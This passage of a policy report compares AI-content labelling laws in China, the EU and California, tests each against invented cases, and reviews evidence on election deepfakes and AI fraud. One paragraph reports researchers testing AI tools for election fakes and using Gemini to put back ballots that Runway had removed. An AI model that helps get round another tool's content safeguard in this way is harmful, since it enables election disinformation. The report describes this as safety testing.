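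No court appears to have decided whether the Minnesota ban violates the First Amendment. Mendez's reasoning would count against it, since a ban restricts more speech than a disclaimer does. Minnesota can reply that its law requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, while AB 2839 depended only on a video's likely effect. But this requirement may not protect satirists, since they often want to influence elections too.

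### Do legislators choose their reasons with judges in mind?

A law that prevents fraud or informs consumers is easier to defend in court than one that corrects political falsehood, so legislators have a reason to write "fraud" and "consumers" into a bill even if they are mainly worried about elections. If they do this often, the stated aims of American labelling laws are partly legal tactics and reveal less about why the laws exist.

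Some evidence fits this suspicion, such as the "consumer protection" heading on California's AI Transparency Act and the argument that New York's rule on synthetic actors protects consumers. Legislators also follow the court cases. In January 2026, for example, Vermont senators working on their own bill, S.23, received a copy of Mendez's ruling on AB 2839.

The history of AB 2655 suggests otherwise. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, a legislative analysis warned that the bill burdened core political speech and would face strict scrutiny. The legislature passed it anyway and openly gave "free and fair" elections as the aim. Stating that aim did little legal harm, because Mendez accepted the protection of elections as a compelling interest. When California widened the AI Transparency Act in 2026, it again listed election integrity alongside fraud. A purely tactical drafter would have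 left election integrity out. China and the EU also cite fraud, even though neither has to satisfy the First Amendment.

In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by its content must face strict scrutiny, even if the government's motive is harmless. A rule that applies only to videos of candidates will therefore face strict scrutiny even if its preamble says the purpose is to protect consumers.

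The useful changes legislators can make are to the law itself. For example, most states have chosen disclaimers over bans. The AI Transparency Act treats a fake image of a senator the same as a fake image of a sunset, and it places its duties on companies instead of speakers. Lobbying and cost may explain part of that design, but a constitutional lawyer would also recommend it. The Constitution has probably influenced what American labelling laws require more than the reasons legislators give for them.

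### The case for narrow election labels

Some advocates of election rules think labels can survive in court. In June 2025 the Campaign Legal Center, which works on election law, filed a brief defending AB 2839 and its disclaimers (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), the privacy group EPIC compared the law to existing laws against impersonating officials and exploiting a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 covered more than those laws do.

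The best precedent for requiring AI labels on political advertisements is Citizens United v. FEC (2010). The Supreme Court allowed companies to spend money on election advertising but upheld the rule that the advertisements must identify who is responsible for them. A short, readable "made with AI" notice on a paid political advertisement would closely resemble that disclosure. Mendez's ruling leaves some room for such a notice, since he objected to a label required only of satirists and contrasted it with a general duty to label deceptive content.

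The defenders would still have to address X Corp. v. Bonta, a 2024 case about a California law on social media companies' reports. The Ninth Circuit held that even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. The state would then have to prove that a label is necessary, and according to Alliance Defending Freedom, California's expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited.

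Mendez suggested several narrower laws, but most would not be labelling laws. A state could prohibit false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or speech that actually intimidates voters. It could also allow only the injured candidate to sue. Banning a robocall that gives the wrong election day makes more sense than requiring a notice that AI produced the voice.

Defenders of label laws are probably right about paid advertisements, where the notice is small and voters already expect some disclosure. Their case is weaker for posts by private individuals, which include the satire that courts protect most strongly and the anonymous hoaxes that worry voters most. A label law narrow enough to be safe in court would mainly apply to campaigns.

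### Would California's duties on AI companies pass?

No challenge to the AI Transparency Act appears to have reached a court by early December 2026. The hidden mark the act requires should be easier to defend than the election laws, because viewers don't see it and so it cannot spoil a joke. It also records only facts about the company's own product, and the company does not have to judge whether a picture is true or harmful.

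That description fits the Zauderer test fairly well, but a court might not apply the test, because Zauderer concerned an advertisement and a generated picture is usually not one. A user could argue that the state has attached a statement to their art, or a company could argue that its system's output is its own protected expression. If a judge accepted either argument and applied strict scrutiny, the Act's breadth would be a weakness, because it requires marks on millions of pictures that deceive nobody.

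The closest test is a dispute over AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, says the law compels speech. A trial judge refused to suspend it, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face but thinks the case is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments. xAI also says the law exposes trade secrets, an objection that would be hard to make about a mark containing little more than the company's name.

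California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 serves an important interest in transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speakers against the state, filed a brief supporting California in July 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, according to its announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, user awareness will have a firmer legal basis as a reason for labels.

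A November 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reports also gives California some encouragement. The court allowed the state to make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Companies know more about their own operations than about indirect emissions or future risks, and an AI company knows the name and version of its system.

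The coming requirement that large platforms show users a file's provenance data is more vulnerable to legal challenge. If adding a label to a post counts as editing it, as Mendez held, a platform could argue that Section 230 blocks this requirement too. California could answer that the notice only displays information that came with the file, without any judgement about the post. The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2655 may settle which argument wins, and so whether Californians will see a notice.

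## What happens to the same fake under the three sets of rules?

China and the EU both require speakers to label AI-generated content, but American courts have made it hard for California to do the same. To show the practical difference, this section applies all three sets of rules, as they stood in early December 2026, to the same four invented items.

If someone made each item with a public AI generator, the company behind the generator must nearly always put a machine-readable mark in the output. This duty comes from Article 5 of China's 2025 Measures, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act and Section 22757.3 of California's AI Transparency Act (in the Legislature's 2024 text). The only exception is writing, which California's Act does not cover. The three jurisdictions differ much more over who must add a visible label and what people may publish at all.

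### A satirical video of the national leader

A small comedy company makes its money from online videos. It uses AI to create a video of the country's leader crying after failing to find an affordable flat, and the video is obviously a joke.

In the EU, the company must disclose the deepfake under Article 50(4), but because the satire is evident, it may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the video. The European Commission gives the similar example of an altered picture that places a politician in a humorous scene to criticise certain policies. If a private person had made the video for fun, Article 2(10) would remove this duty. The leader could still challenge a labelled video under national laws that protect a person's image or voice.

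In China, Article 17 of the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions requires the generator's provider to label content that could mislead the public. That duty might not cover obvious satire, but Article 10 of the Measures still requires the company to declare that the video is AI-made when posting it. DDG, a French law firm, notes that the Chinese rules have no exception for satire or art. Other rules could contain one, because the CAC says separate state rules on news, film and art take precedence over the Measures.

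Even a correctly labelled video would very probably be unlawful, however. Article 6 of the Provisions, which appears in English in Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, bans using the technology to damage the nation's reputation or disrupt social order, and it makes no exception for labelled content. Article 14 also requires a person's separate consent before anyone edits their face or voice, as ocpl explains, and a leader is unlikely to consent to being mocked.

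California's AI Transparency Act requires nothing from the comedy company. A political committee that ran the video as an advertisement would have to include the AI disclaimer required by AB 2355, which *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists among the state's enacted laws. If the leader were a candidate, AB 2839, which a federal judge ruled against in 2025, could also apply during an election campaign. Its satire notice is the only label in these four cases that could make an otherwise unlawful video lawful.

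### A news report that an editor has checked

A newspaper has AI write a report on the closure of a local hospital. An editor who knows the subject checks the facts, and the paper publishes the report online under its own name.

EU law requires no visible label here. The second part of Article 50(4) exempts the report because a person has examined its substance and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. The AI company's duty under Article 50(2) still applies, so software might recognise the text as AI-written.

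China's Measures contain no exemption for edited text. According to *deep synthesis internet information services*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, Article 17 requires a prominent label on AI writing that imitates a human author and could cause confusion. If the newspaper posts the report on a platform, it must also declare the use of AI under Article 10 of the Measures, unless separate rules on news publishing override this requirement.

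In China, Article 6 of the Provisions allows people to repost AI-made news only from state-approved sources, so someone who reposts an accurate, carefully checked and correctly labelled report can break the law if it came from an unapproved outlet. China and the EU both want someone to answer for the news, but the EU accepts any publisher that takes responsibility, while China relies on outlets its government chooses.

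In California, nobody has to label the report, whether or not an editor has read it. If an AI-made photograph were printed beside the text, the Act would require only that the company whose system made the photograph put a hidden mark in it.

### An investment advertisement with a celebrity's cloned face

An investment company uses AI to show a film star recommending its fund. The star never agreed to appear.

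A label would not make this advertisement lawful in any of the three jurisdictions. In the EU, Article 50(4) requires the advertiser to label it, and the duty also applies to a company abroad that directs the advertisement at people in the EU. If the advertiser hired an agency and left the use of AI to it, the agency would have the duty instead. The lighter rule for creative work would not apply, because the video exists to sell a product. A labelled advertisement could still break the rules on misleading advertising and violate the star's rights.

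A label would also leave in place the most important false belief, that the star endorsed the fund. Stars can license their faces to advertisers, so viewers who read "AI-generated" may conclude that the star approved a digital copy.

China requires more parties to act. The provider must label the cloned face under Article 17, the advertiser must declare it under Article 10 of the Measures, and the platform must add a notice under Article 6 of the Measures if it finds a mark, a declaration or other signs of AI. Using the star's face without consent remains unlawful. Financial advertisements must also meet rules that eight government bodies issued in April 2026 and that took effect on 30 September. The law firm Han Kun describes these in *大一统的尝试* (2026) as the first uniform rules for marketing all kinds of financial products online, with more protection for consumers and investors.

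In California, the AI company must add its hidden mark, but the AI Transparency Act does not require the advertiser to tell viewers anything. The star could sue under Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code, which covers the commercial use of a person's likeness without consent, and the state could prosecute any fraud. The 2026 law on synthetic performers will not apply if it follows New York's definition, which leaves out recognisable people. An advertiser would then have to disclose an invented actor but not a faked celebrity, a difference that makes sense only because other laws already protect the celebrity.

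### A landscape that harms nobody

A private user generates a picture of a mountain lake at sunset and posts it on social media without comment. Nobody loses money or votes differently because of it.

Of the three jurisdictions, only China requires anything from this user. If the picture looks like an ink painting, Article 17 probably doesn't require the provider to add a visible label, since nobody would mistake the lake for a real one. But under Article 10 of the Measures, the user must declare all AI content, however harmless, and the platform must then add a notice. The social media app Rednote warns users that it will restrict the reach of undeclared AI posts and may suspend repeat offenders, according to ocpl.

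ByteDance's image generator Dreamina puts a visible watermark on pictures made by free users but not on those made by paying customers. Paying customers must still declare the pictures when they post them. Article 18 of the 2022 Provisions, which CYRILLA reproduces in English, also prohibits anyone from deleting, altering or concealing the required labels.

In the EU, Article 2(10) exempts the user because the post is personal. *Drowning in AI Slop* notes that most of the largest platforms have introduced their own AI labels, so viewers may see one anyway. A label could be required if a tourist board used a realistic version of the picture to attract visitors. The board would be a deployer, and an invented lake that people could take for a real destination would probably count as a deepfake.

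California's Act does not require the user or the tourist board to label the picture. But from January 2027, large platforms there must show users the information about the file's origin contained in its provenance data. A Californian may then see much the same notice as a viewer in China, but the user who posts the picture will not have to declare anything.

### The six reasons side by side

In all three jurisdictions, labeling content that is illegal for other reasons usually doesn't make it legal. China prohibits more kinds of content than the European Union or the United States, which is why the satirical video fares much worse there.

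The table compares the reasons for the labelling rules. "Stated" means officials or legislators have given the reason, and "visible" means the design of the rules fits the reason. The California column covers only the AI Transparency Act and its amendments.

| Reason | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public order | Stated and visible: officials cite social stability, and Article 6 of the Provisions bans content that disrupts order | Absent: the Commission's list of risks does not include unrest | Absent: the official findings name other harms |
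| Truthful elections and news | Stated and visible for news: the CAC cites false information, and platforms must check files. Absent for elections | Stated and visible: Recital 136 cites elections, and unedited AI news needs a label | Stated: the 2026 findings cite election integrity, but the Act excludes text |
| Fraud prevention | Stated and visible: officials cite deepfake fraud, and the Measures ban tools for maliciously removing labels | Stated and visible: Recital 133 cites fraud, and open-source systems must also add marks | Stated and visible: the 2026 findings cite fraud, and small AI companies must also add marks |
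| Protection from manipulation | Absent: the labelling rules do not mention it | Stated and visible: Recital 133 cites it, and chatbots must identify themselves | Absent: the Act does not cover chatbot conversations |
| User awareness | Stated and visible: the CAC wants labels to alert users, and platforms must add notices | Stated and visible: the Commission cites a right to be informed, and even truthful avatars need labels | Stated and visible: the bill's author wants people to decide what to trust, and companies must offer checking tools |
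| Traceability | Stated and visible: the CAC cites tracing, and providers must keep logs | Absent: the Commission tells companies not to process information about creators | Visible for companies only: the mark names the AI company, but checking tools withhold personal data |

Two of the Chinese entries are based on the CAC's announcement of the Measures, available at zgm.cn, which gives labels two functions, alerting people and helping with "supervision and tracing" (监督溯源). China does address manipulation outside its labelling rules. According to DLA Piper, a December 2025 draft on AI with human-like personalities would make providers caution people about overusing the service and step in if someone seems to be getting addicted.

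Fraud prevention and user awareness are the only reasons that are both stated and reflected in the rules in all three places, but their weight varies. The EU speaks most openly of a right to be informed, yet it lets a private user post a realistic image of an invented lake without disclosing that it is fake, while China requires disclosure.

### Do the rules share one philosophy?

When China published the Measures in March 2025, Jin Bo, of the police ministry's research institute, argued that labelling rules around the world shared "a consistent philosophy" of shifting from reviewing content to controlling risks when it is generated, according to Geopolitechs.

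The evidence for this was weak at the time. Jin's American and British examples were proposals, the Australian one was an interim response to a consultation, and the EU's labelling duties would not apply for another 17 months. The claim looks stronger now that California's Act is in force, because all three jurisdictions require the video, the advertisement and the landscape to carry a mark from the moment of generation.

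However, China has added these early controls to its existing review of content, so what happens to the satirical video there still depends on what officials think of its message. Jin's description also leaves out the purpose of the controls, which one would expect a shared philosophy to include.

Others divide the jurisdictions by their values, but they disagree on how. A report from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, calls American regulation soft and focused on development, European regulation strong and focused on security, and Chinese regulation a middle path. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, associate the EU with fundamental rights and transparency, and China with content safety and a balance between development and security. Kramer (2026), in *Tackling regulatory gaps in AI*, a student article from Amsterdam, argues that the EU and China have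 very different goals, with China more focused on innovation and state control.

These descriptions concern AI law in general, and some fit labelling rules poorly. China's labelling rules place more duties on users and platforms than the EU's do, so they are not a middle path. Zhang and colleagues call the Chinese and European approaches complementary, but they were choosing laws for a test of AI models and did not compare labelling rules.

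The better argument that China and the EU share a purpose is that both want to prevent deception. According to ocpl, China made its rules of 2019, 2022 and 2025 because it feared that synthetic content would pass as real and deceive the public. DDG also says that both want to preserve public trust. The advertisement supports this view, because both require a visible label on a cloned face that could mislead investors. But preventing deception does not explain why China would forbid an obvious joke about its leader or make somebody declare a painted lake.

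Even within China, scholars give the labelling duty more than one purpose. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a law article, argues that the duty serves public regulation and also helps decide who is responsible in private disputes. The article criticises the Measures for overlapping duties and missing remedies, and suggests exceptions to make them less rigid. Jin is therefore right that the rules share a method, but their purposes overlap only in part.

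### Similar marks for different uses

Hidden marks are hardest to add to text, because a sentence has much less room than a photograph for a signal that nobody notices. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) points out that only the EU requires such marks in text, while China encourages them.

China's technical standard specifies the size of a visible label but sets no minimum accuracy for detecting AI content, and the EU's code of practice discusses error rates but sets no limits on them, according to ocpl. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) reports that neither China nor the EU requires tests of whether detection works equally well across languages, types of cultural content and groups of people. If detection works badly in a minority language, its speakers get less protection from fraud and less reliable information, whatever the government's main reason for the rule.

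Li Wenlong (2026) accepts that China, the EU and the United States emphasise different things, but calls for cooperation across borders and platforms (*AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*). Governments could cooperate on a label format without agreeing on a purpose, because a mark that more software can read helps both a voter checking a video and an investigator looking for its maker.

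For the picture of the lake, California's mark contains at least as much detail as the one China requires from a provider. But in China the platform also reads the mark, adds its own code and knows the account holder's identity. Neither California nor the EU designed its mark to trace the picture to the person who made it.

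## Do deepfakes mislead voters and news readers, and would labels help?

When a fake recording comes out the night before the polls open, the main questions are whether voters believe it, whether it changes how they vote, and whether a label could reach them in time. A mark in the file that could identify the recording's maker makes little difference to those voters.

In a March 2026 Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans thought AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterm elections. An expert quoted in The Express Tribune (2026) warned that the damage people can do to the credibility of elections "very much risks being supercharged". Governments have acted on such fears. Abbas and colleagues counted new laws, bills and policies on false or harmful online information, rising from 11 in 2016 to 71 in 2025,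 and found that the newer ones more often target deepfakes and election interference.

### Two fakes on the eve of a vote

#### New Hampshire, January 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told Democrats to save their vote for November, although they could vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from a New Orleans street magician, who spent 20 minutes and $1 making it, according to PolitiFact. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

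On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, ruled that an AI-cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the consent of the person they are calling before they use one. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number he called from, which would have been just as illegal with a human voice. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

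Nobody knows whether the call kept anyone from voting. Biden won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, doubt that the call had much effect, because it could work only on people who believed the president was personally calling to ask them not to vote.

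A labelling requirement would probably have changed nothing for these voters. The man behind the calls disguised his number, so he was unlikely to disclose that the voice was artificial, and ordinary phones do not check calls for machine-readable marks. A mark might have helped investigators, but they were able to trace the calls through telephone records. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message, and then no AI rule would have applied.

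#### Slovakia, September 2023

The Slovak case is closer to what legislators fear. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka called the recording a fake, as did Tódová's newspaper, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovakia's pre-election quiet period limited what politicians and the media could say in response, and Facebook's policy on manipulated media covered only video at the time.

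Šimečka's party came second with about 18% of the vote. Smer, the party of Robert Fico, won about 23%, and Fico became prime minister. There is only poor evidence for some commentators' claim that this was the first election decided by a deepfake. Smer had led most polls for months. Two exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but they questioned people who had voted after the recording came out, so the recording can hardly explain why those polls differed from the result. The parties finished nearly 150,000 votes apart, so to change who came first, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Šimečka to Fico or keep twice as many of Šimečka's supporters at home. Nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it.

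In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that the attention to the deepfake had obscured older problems, such as politicians who spread falsehoods themselves and low trust in institutions. That seems right, though the recording may still have lost Šimečka some votes.

A label could have helped more here than in New Hampshire, because people heard the recording on platforms that could attach a notice, during hours when journalists and politicians had to limit what they said publicly. Today's EU rules would not guarantee a label, because they exempt private individuals and let platforms decide whether to act on a machine-readable mark.

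### What researchers counted in 2024

To find out how typical such cases were, Kapoor and Narayanan took all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and sorted them by apparent intent. They classed fake footage of candidates saying things they never said as deceptive, but not parodies, openly translated speeches or chatbot errors. For each deceptive item, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

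Half of the items, 39 of 78, were not deceptive. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to want better campaign material rather than to mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have done the same job as AI in the deceptive cases for a few hundred dollars at most.

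Older methods of deception were also more common. Among the falsehoods about the US election that the News Literacy Project documented, "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, were seven times as common as AI content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In a video from India, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict victory for Prime Minister Narendra Modi because somebody had cut out the word "not". An AI label could not have helped because nobody had used AI, but the EU's Digital Services Act would still let a platform mark such a video.

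Other reviews of that year reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during European elections but almost no evidence that they affected the results, according to VICE. The content mostly reached people who already agreed with it. Bruce Schneier of Harvard, quoted by PolitiFact, said AI did not drive two of the main false stories late in the American campaign, one about people eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

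Some AI content in 2024 tried to persuade people without fooling them. NPR (2024) reported that the Indonesian party Golkar used AI to make a video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Few viewers probably needed a label to know that this was not a new recording, and if it won votes, it probably did so through nostalgia.

All these counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. Brookings reports that its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples around the time of the presidential election. A Purdue University team that also counted posts by ordinary users found just under 500 going back to 2017, and even that collection was nowhere near representative. A fake that fools everyone never enters a database, so Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of one half is best read as the share of fakes that attracted attention.

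### The midterms of November 2026

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The main count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, which found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. The table combines the group's first count of 2026 (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*), its September update (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and its October figures as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The total after the election comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

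| Date of count | AI advertisements | Spending | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads without an AI notice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 70% | – | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 4 September 2026 | at least 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | over 70% | Rogelberg |
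| 12 November 2026 | – | $187 million | 90% | – | Deck |

Many of these advertisements were not deepfakes. The project counts any advertisement made partly with AI, even one that uses AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake. The researchers warn that their totals are too low because undisclosed AI is hard to spot. They search for advertisements with AI notices, which makes them more likely to find labelled ones, so the true share without a notice is probably higher than 70%. Sponsors who left out a notice did not necessarily break the law, because no federal rule requires one and many state laws cover only deceptive uses.

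The notices did not always appear where viewers most needed them. During the Texas primaries, YouTube labeled a parody "Altered or synthetic content" when it came from a channel that depicts public figures as small children. Senator John Cornyn's fake video of his Republican rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" was more sophisticated but had no disclosure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

#### The deepfaked candidate who won

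Some of the best-known examples come from the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, ran advertisements in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico talked about God and gender and, in one of them, wrote in a Bible with a crayon. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that Paxton drew on Talarico's real statements but changed some of the wording and left out context. PolitiFact reported that an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more advertisements with AI content mocking Talarico.

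Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. His win is consistent with the title's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, but it doesn't prove it. He might have won by more without them, and a small effect would be hard to detect in a good year for Democrats. No study appears to have estimated how many votes AI advertising changed in 2026.

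A clear label on Paxton's advertisements would have shown viewers that the scene of Talarico with a crayon was synthetic, though many may have guessed that. But Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in people who know the scene is synthetic. More importantly, a label wouldn't have shown which of the words Talarico had really spoken.

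Voters seem to object to deepfakes of candidates even when they are labelled. In a poll of 1,568 likely voters by a foundation linked to American political consultants, about nine in ten said it was completely unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with an AI disclosure (Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Talarico appealed to this feeling in one of his own advertisements, which carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

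This dislike of AI may allow labels to deter deceptive advertisements. An experiment that Marketplace (2024) covered before the 2024 election suggested that an AI label can backfire on the candidate whose advertisement carries it. The wording mattered too. Michigan's label uses the word "manipulated", and viewers who saw it mostly assumed ordinary video editing, whereas Florida's label refers to AI. If labels lose candidates votes, campaigns have a reason to leave them off, but a campaign that expects to be caught may also decide not to make the fake. A label law could then protect voters mainly through this deterrence, but only if it were enforced.

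Enforcement was slow in 2026. Oregon's election officials investigated whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, had failed to disclose AI in a series of videos, a test case for a two-year-old state law. They were still investigating in July, after Lockwood had lost the May primary, according to OPB (2026). In New York, Democrats complained about missing labels on a Republican candidate's AI advertisement, and the candidate answered that it was satire, the kind of speech that prevailed in Kohls v. Bonta. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The American Prospect (2026) that legislators would always be addressing "yesterday's problems", though the delay in Oregon was in applying a law that already existed.

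### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that such denials are the main harm from AI media, rather than people falling for fakes.

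The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the American Political Science Review. Participants learned about a real political scandal from a written report or a video. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while another urged supporters to rally against opponents who were spreading lies. For comparison, other participants read an apology or were shown no response.

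Both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician across party groups when used against written reports, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They largely failed against video. Neither version lowered people's general trust in the media.

The reassuring result for video may no longer hold. The article came out online in early 2024, so participants had watched the videos before realistic AI video became cheap and common. Someone who has since seen dozens of convincing fakes has more reason to believe a politician who calls a real video fake. Only repeating the experiment could show whether people have become more willing to believe such claims.

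#### Do labels make the liar's dividend smaller?

Labels can lead people to assume that unlabelled content is real. This implied authenticity is usually a drawback, but it could reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss an unlabelled video as AI-generated. However, it works only by making people trust unlabelled content more in general, which is safe only if few fakes escape the label.

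Wrong labels are worse, because they can discredit genuine images and video. Critics of California's bill pointed out that a liar can run a genuine video through an AI tool so that it gets marked as AI-generated. A liar can also exploit a mark that is technically correct. If somebody photographs a senator with a lobbyist and the phone swaps in a better smile, EU law may require an AI mark on the file. The senator could then cite the mark as proof that the meeting never happened.

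Provenance data from cameras are a more promising answer, because they are direct evidence that a recording is genuine. California will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer this feature from 2028. But most recordings from older devices will lack these data, and politicians may learn to say that a video without them must be fake.

Publicity about deepfakes may add to the problem. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to say, "I don't know what to believe anymore", and then to believe nothing. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper on AI and elections, warns that alarmist talk on the subject could itself lower trust in democracy. Campaigners for labels could therefore help the liars they want to stop if they exaggerate how often fakes decide elections.

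### Have better fakes proved the sceptics wrong?

Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better technology to change their conclusion. They think people look for stories that fit what they already believe, so a more realistic fake mostly reaches the same partisans. They also think the hard part of a disinformation campaign has always been getting people to see a falsehood, and AI does not make that easier.

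The other side can point to how convincing and easy to make the fakes have become. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular AI tools that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran between February and August 2026. All six chatbots tested refused to endorse false claims about elections in writing. But every image, video or sound tool tested produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in one picture with ordinary letters, the researchers used Google's Gemini to put the ballots back.

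The tests also revealed a weakness in labelling, as most chatbots failed to recognise AI-made content, including pictures they had generated themselves, both before and after California's AI Transparency Act took effect. The Act requires companies to provide a checking tool, but a voter who doesn't know about the tool may ask the chatbot instead and get a wrong answer. Gemini put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring but had stopped by October. Voluntary restraint sometimes worked better. ChatGPT had begun to answer requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons, which don't need a label to show that they aren't photographs.

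The midterms weaken the sceptics' point about distribution, because campaigns and their allies paid to show AI advertisements to people who had not looked for them. The sceptics can reply that campaigns have always been able to buy airtime for misleading material, and that Paxton could have hired an actor or played real clips out of context. Kreps thinks Paxton might have done better with the quotations alone. On current evidence, the sceptics are right that nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election. Their case is weaker for local races, where a few hundred votes can decide the outcome and few journalists are available to expose a fake.

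In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. A visible label would have warned readers, but the operatives were hiding the stories' origin from editors too. California's Act doesn't cover text. EU law would require an outlet that published such a story without fact-checking it to label it, but the outlet would not know that AI had written it. A machine-readable mark might have alerted the editors if it had survived in the text and they had checked for it. Checking the facts or telephoning the reporter would have exposed the deception without a mark.

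## Can labels stop scams and impersonation?

China, the EU and California all cite fraud as a reason for AI labels. Fraud is easier to measure than harm to elections, because victims can report how much money they lost. But victims often don't know whether AI played a part, so official figures on AI fraud are much less certain than those on fraud as a whole.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land, an advertising news site. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI losses. Emergency scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims more than $5 million.

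Analysts counted a complaint only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the figure leaves out victims who never realised that a face or voice was synthetic. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher, though some victims may also blame AI for what a human caller did. IC3 treats AI as a tool used in another crime, so the $893 million is already part of the totals for investment fraud, romance scams and other crimes. It also includes scams that used chatbot-written messages, which California's marking duty doesn't cover.

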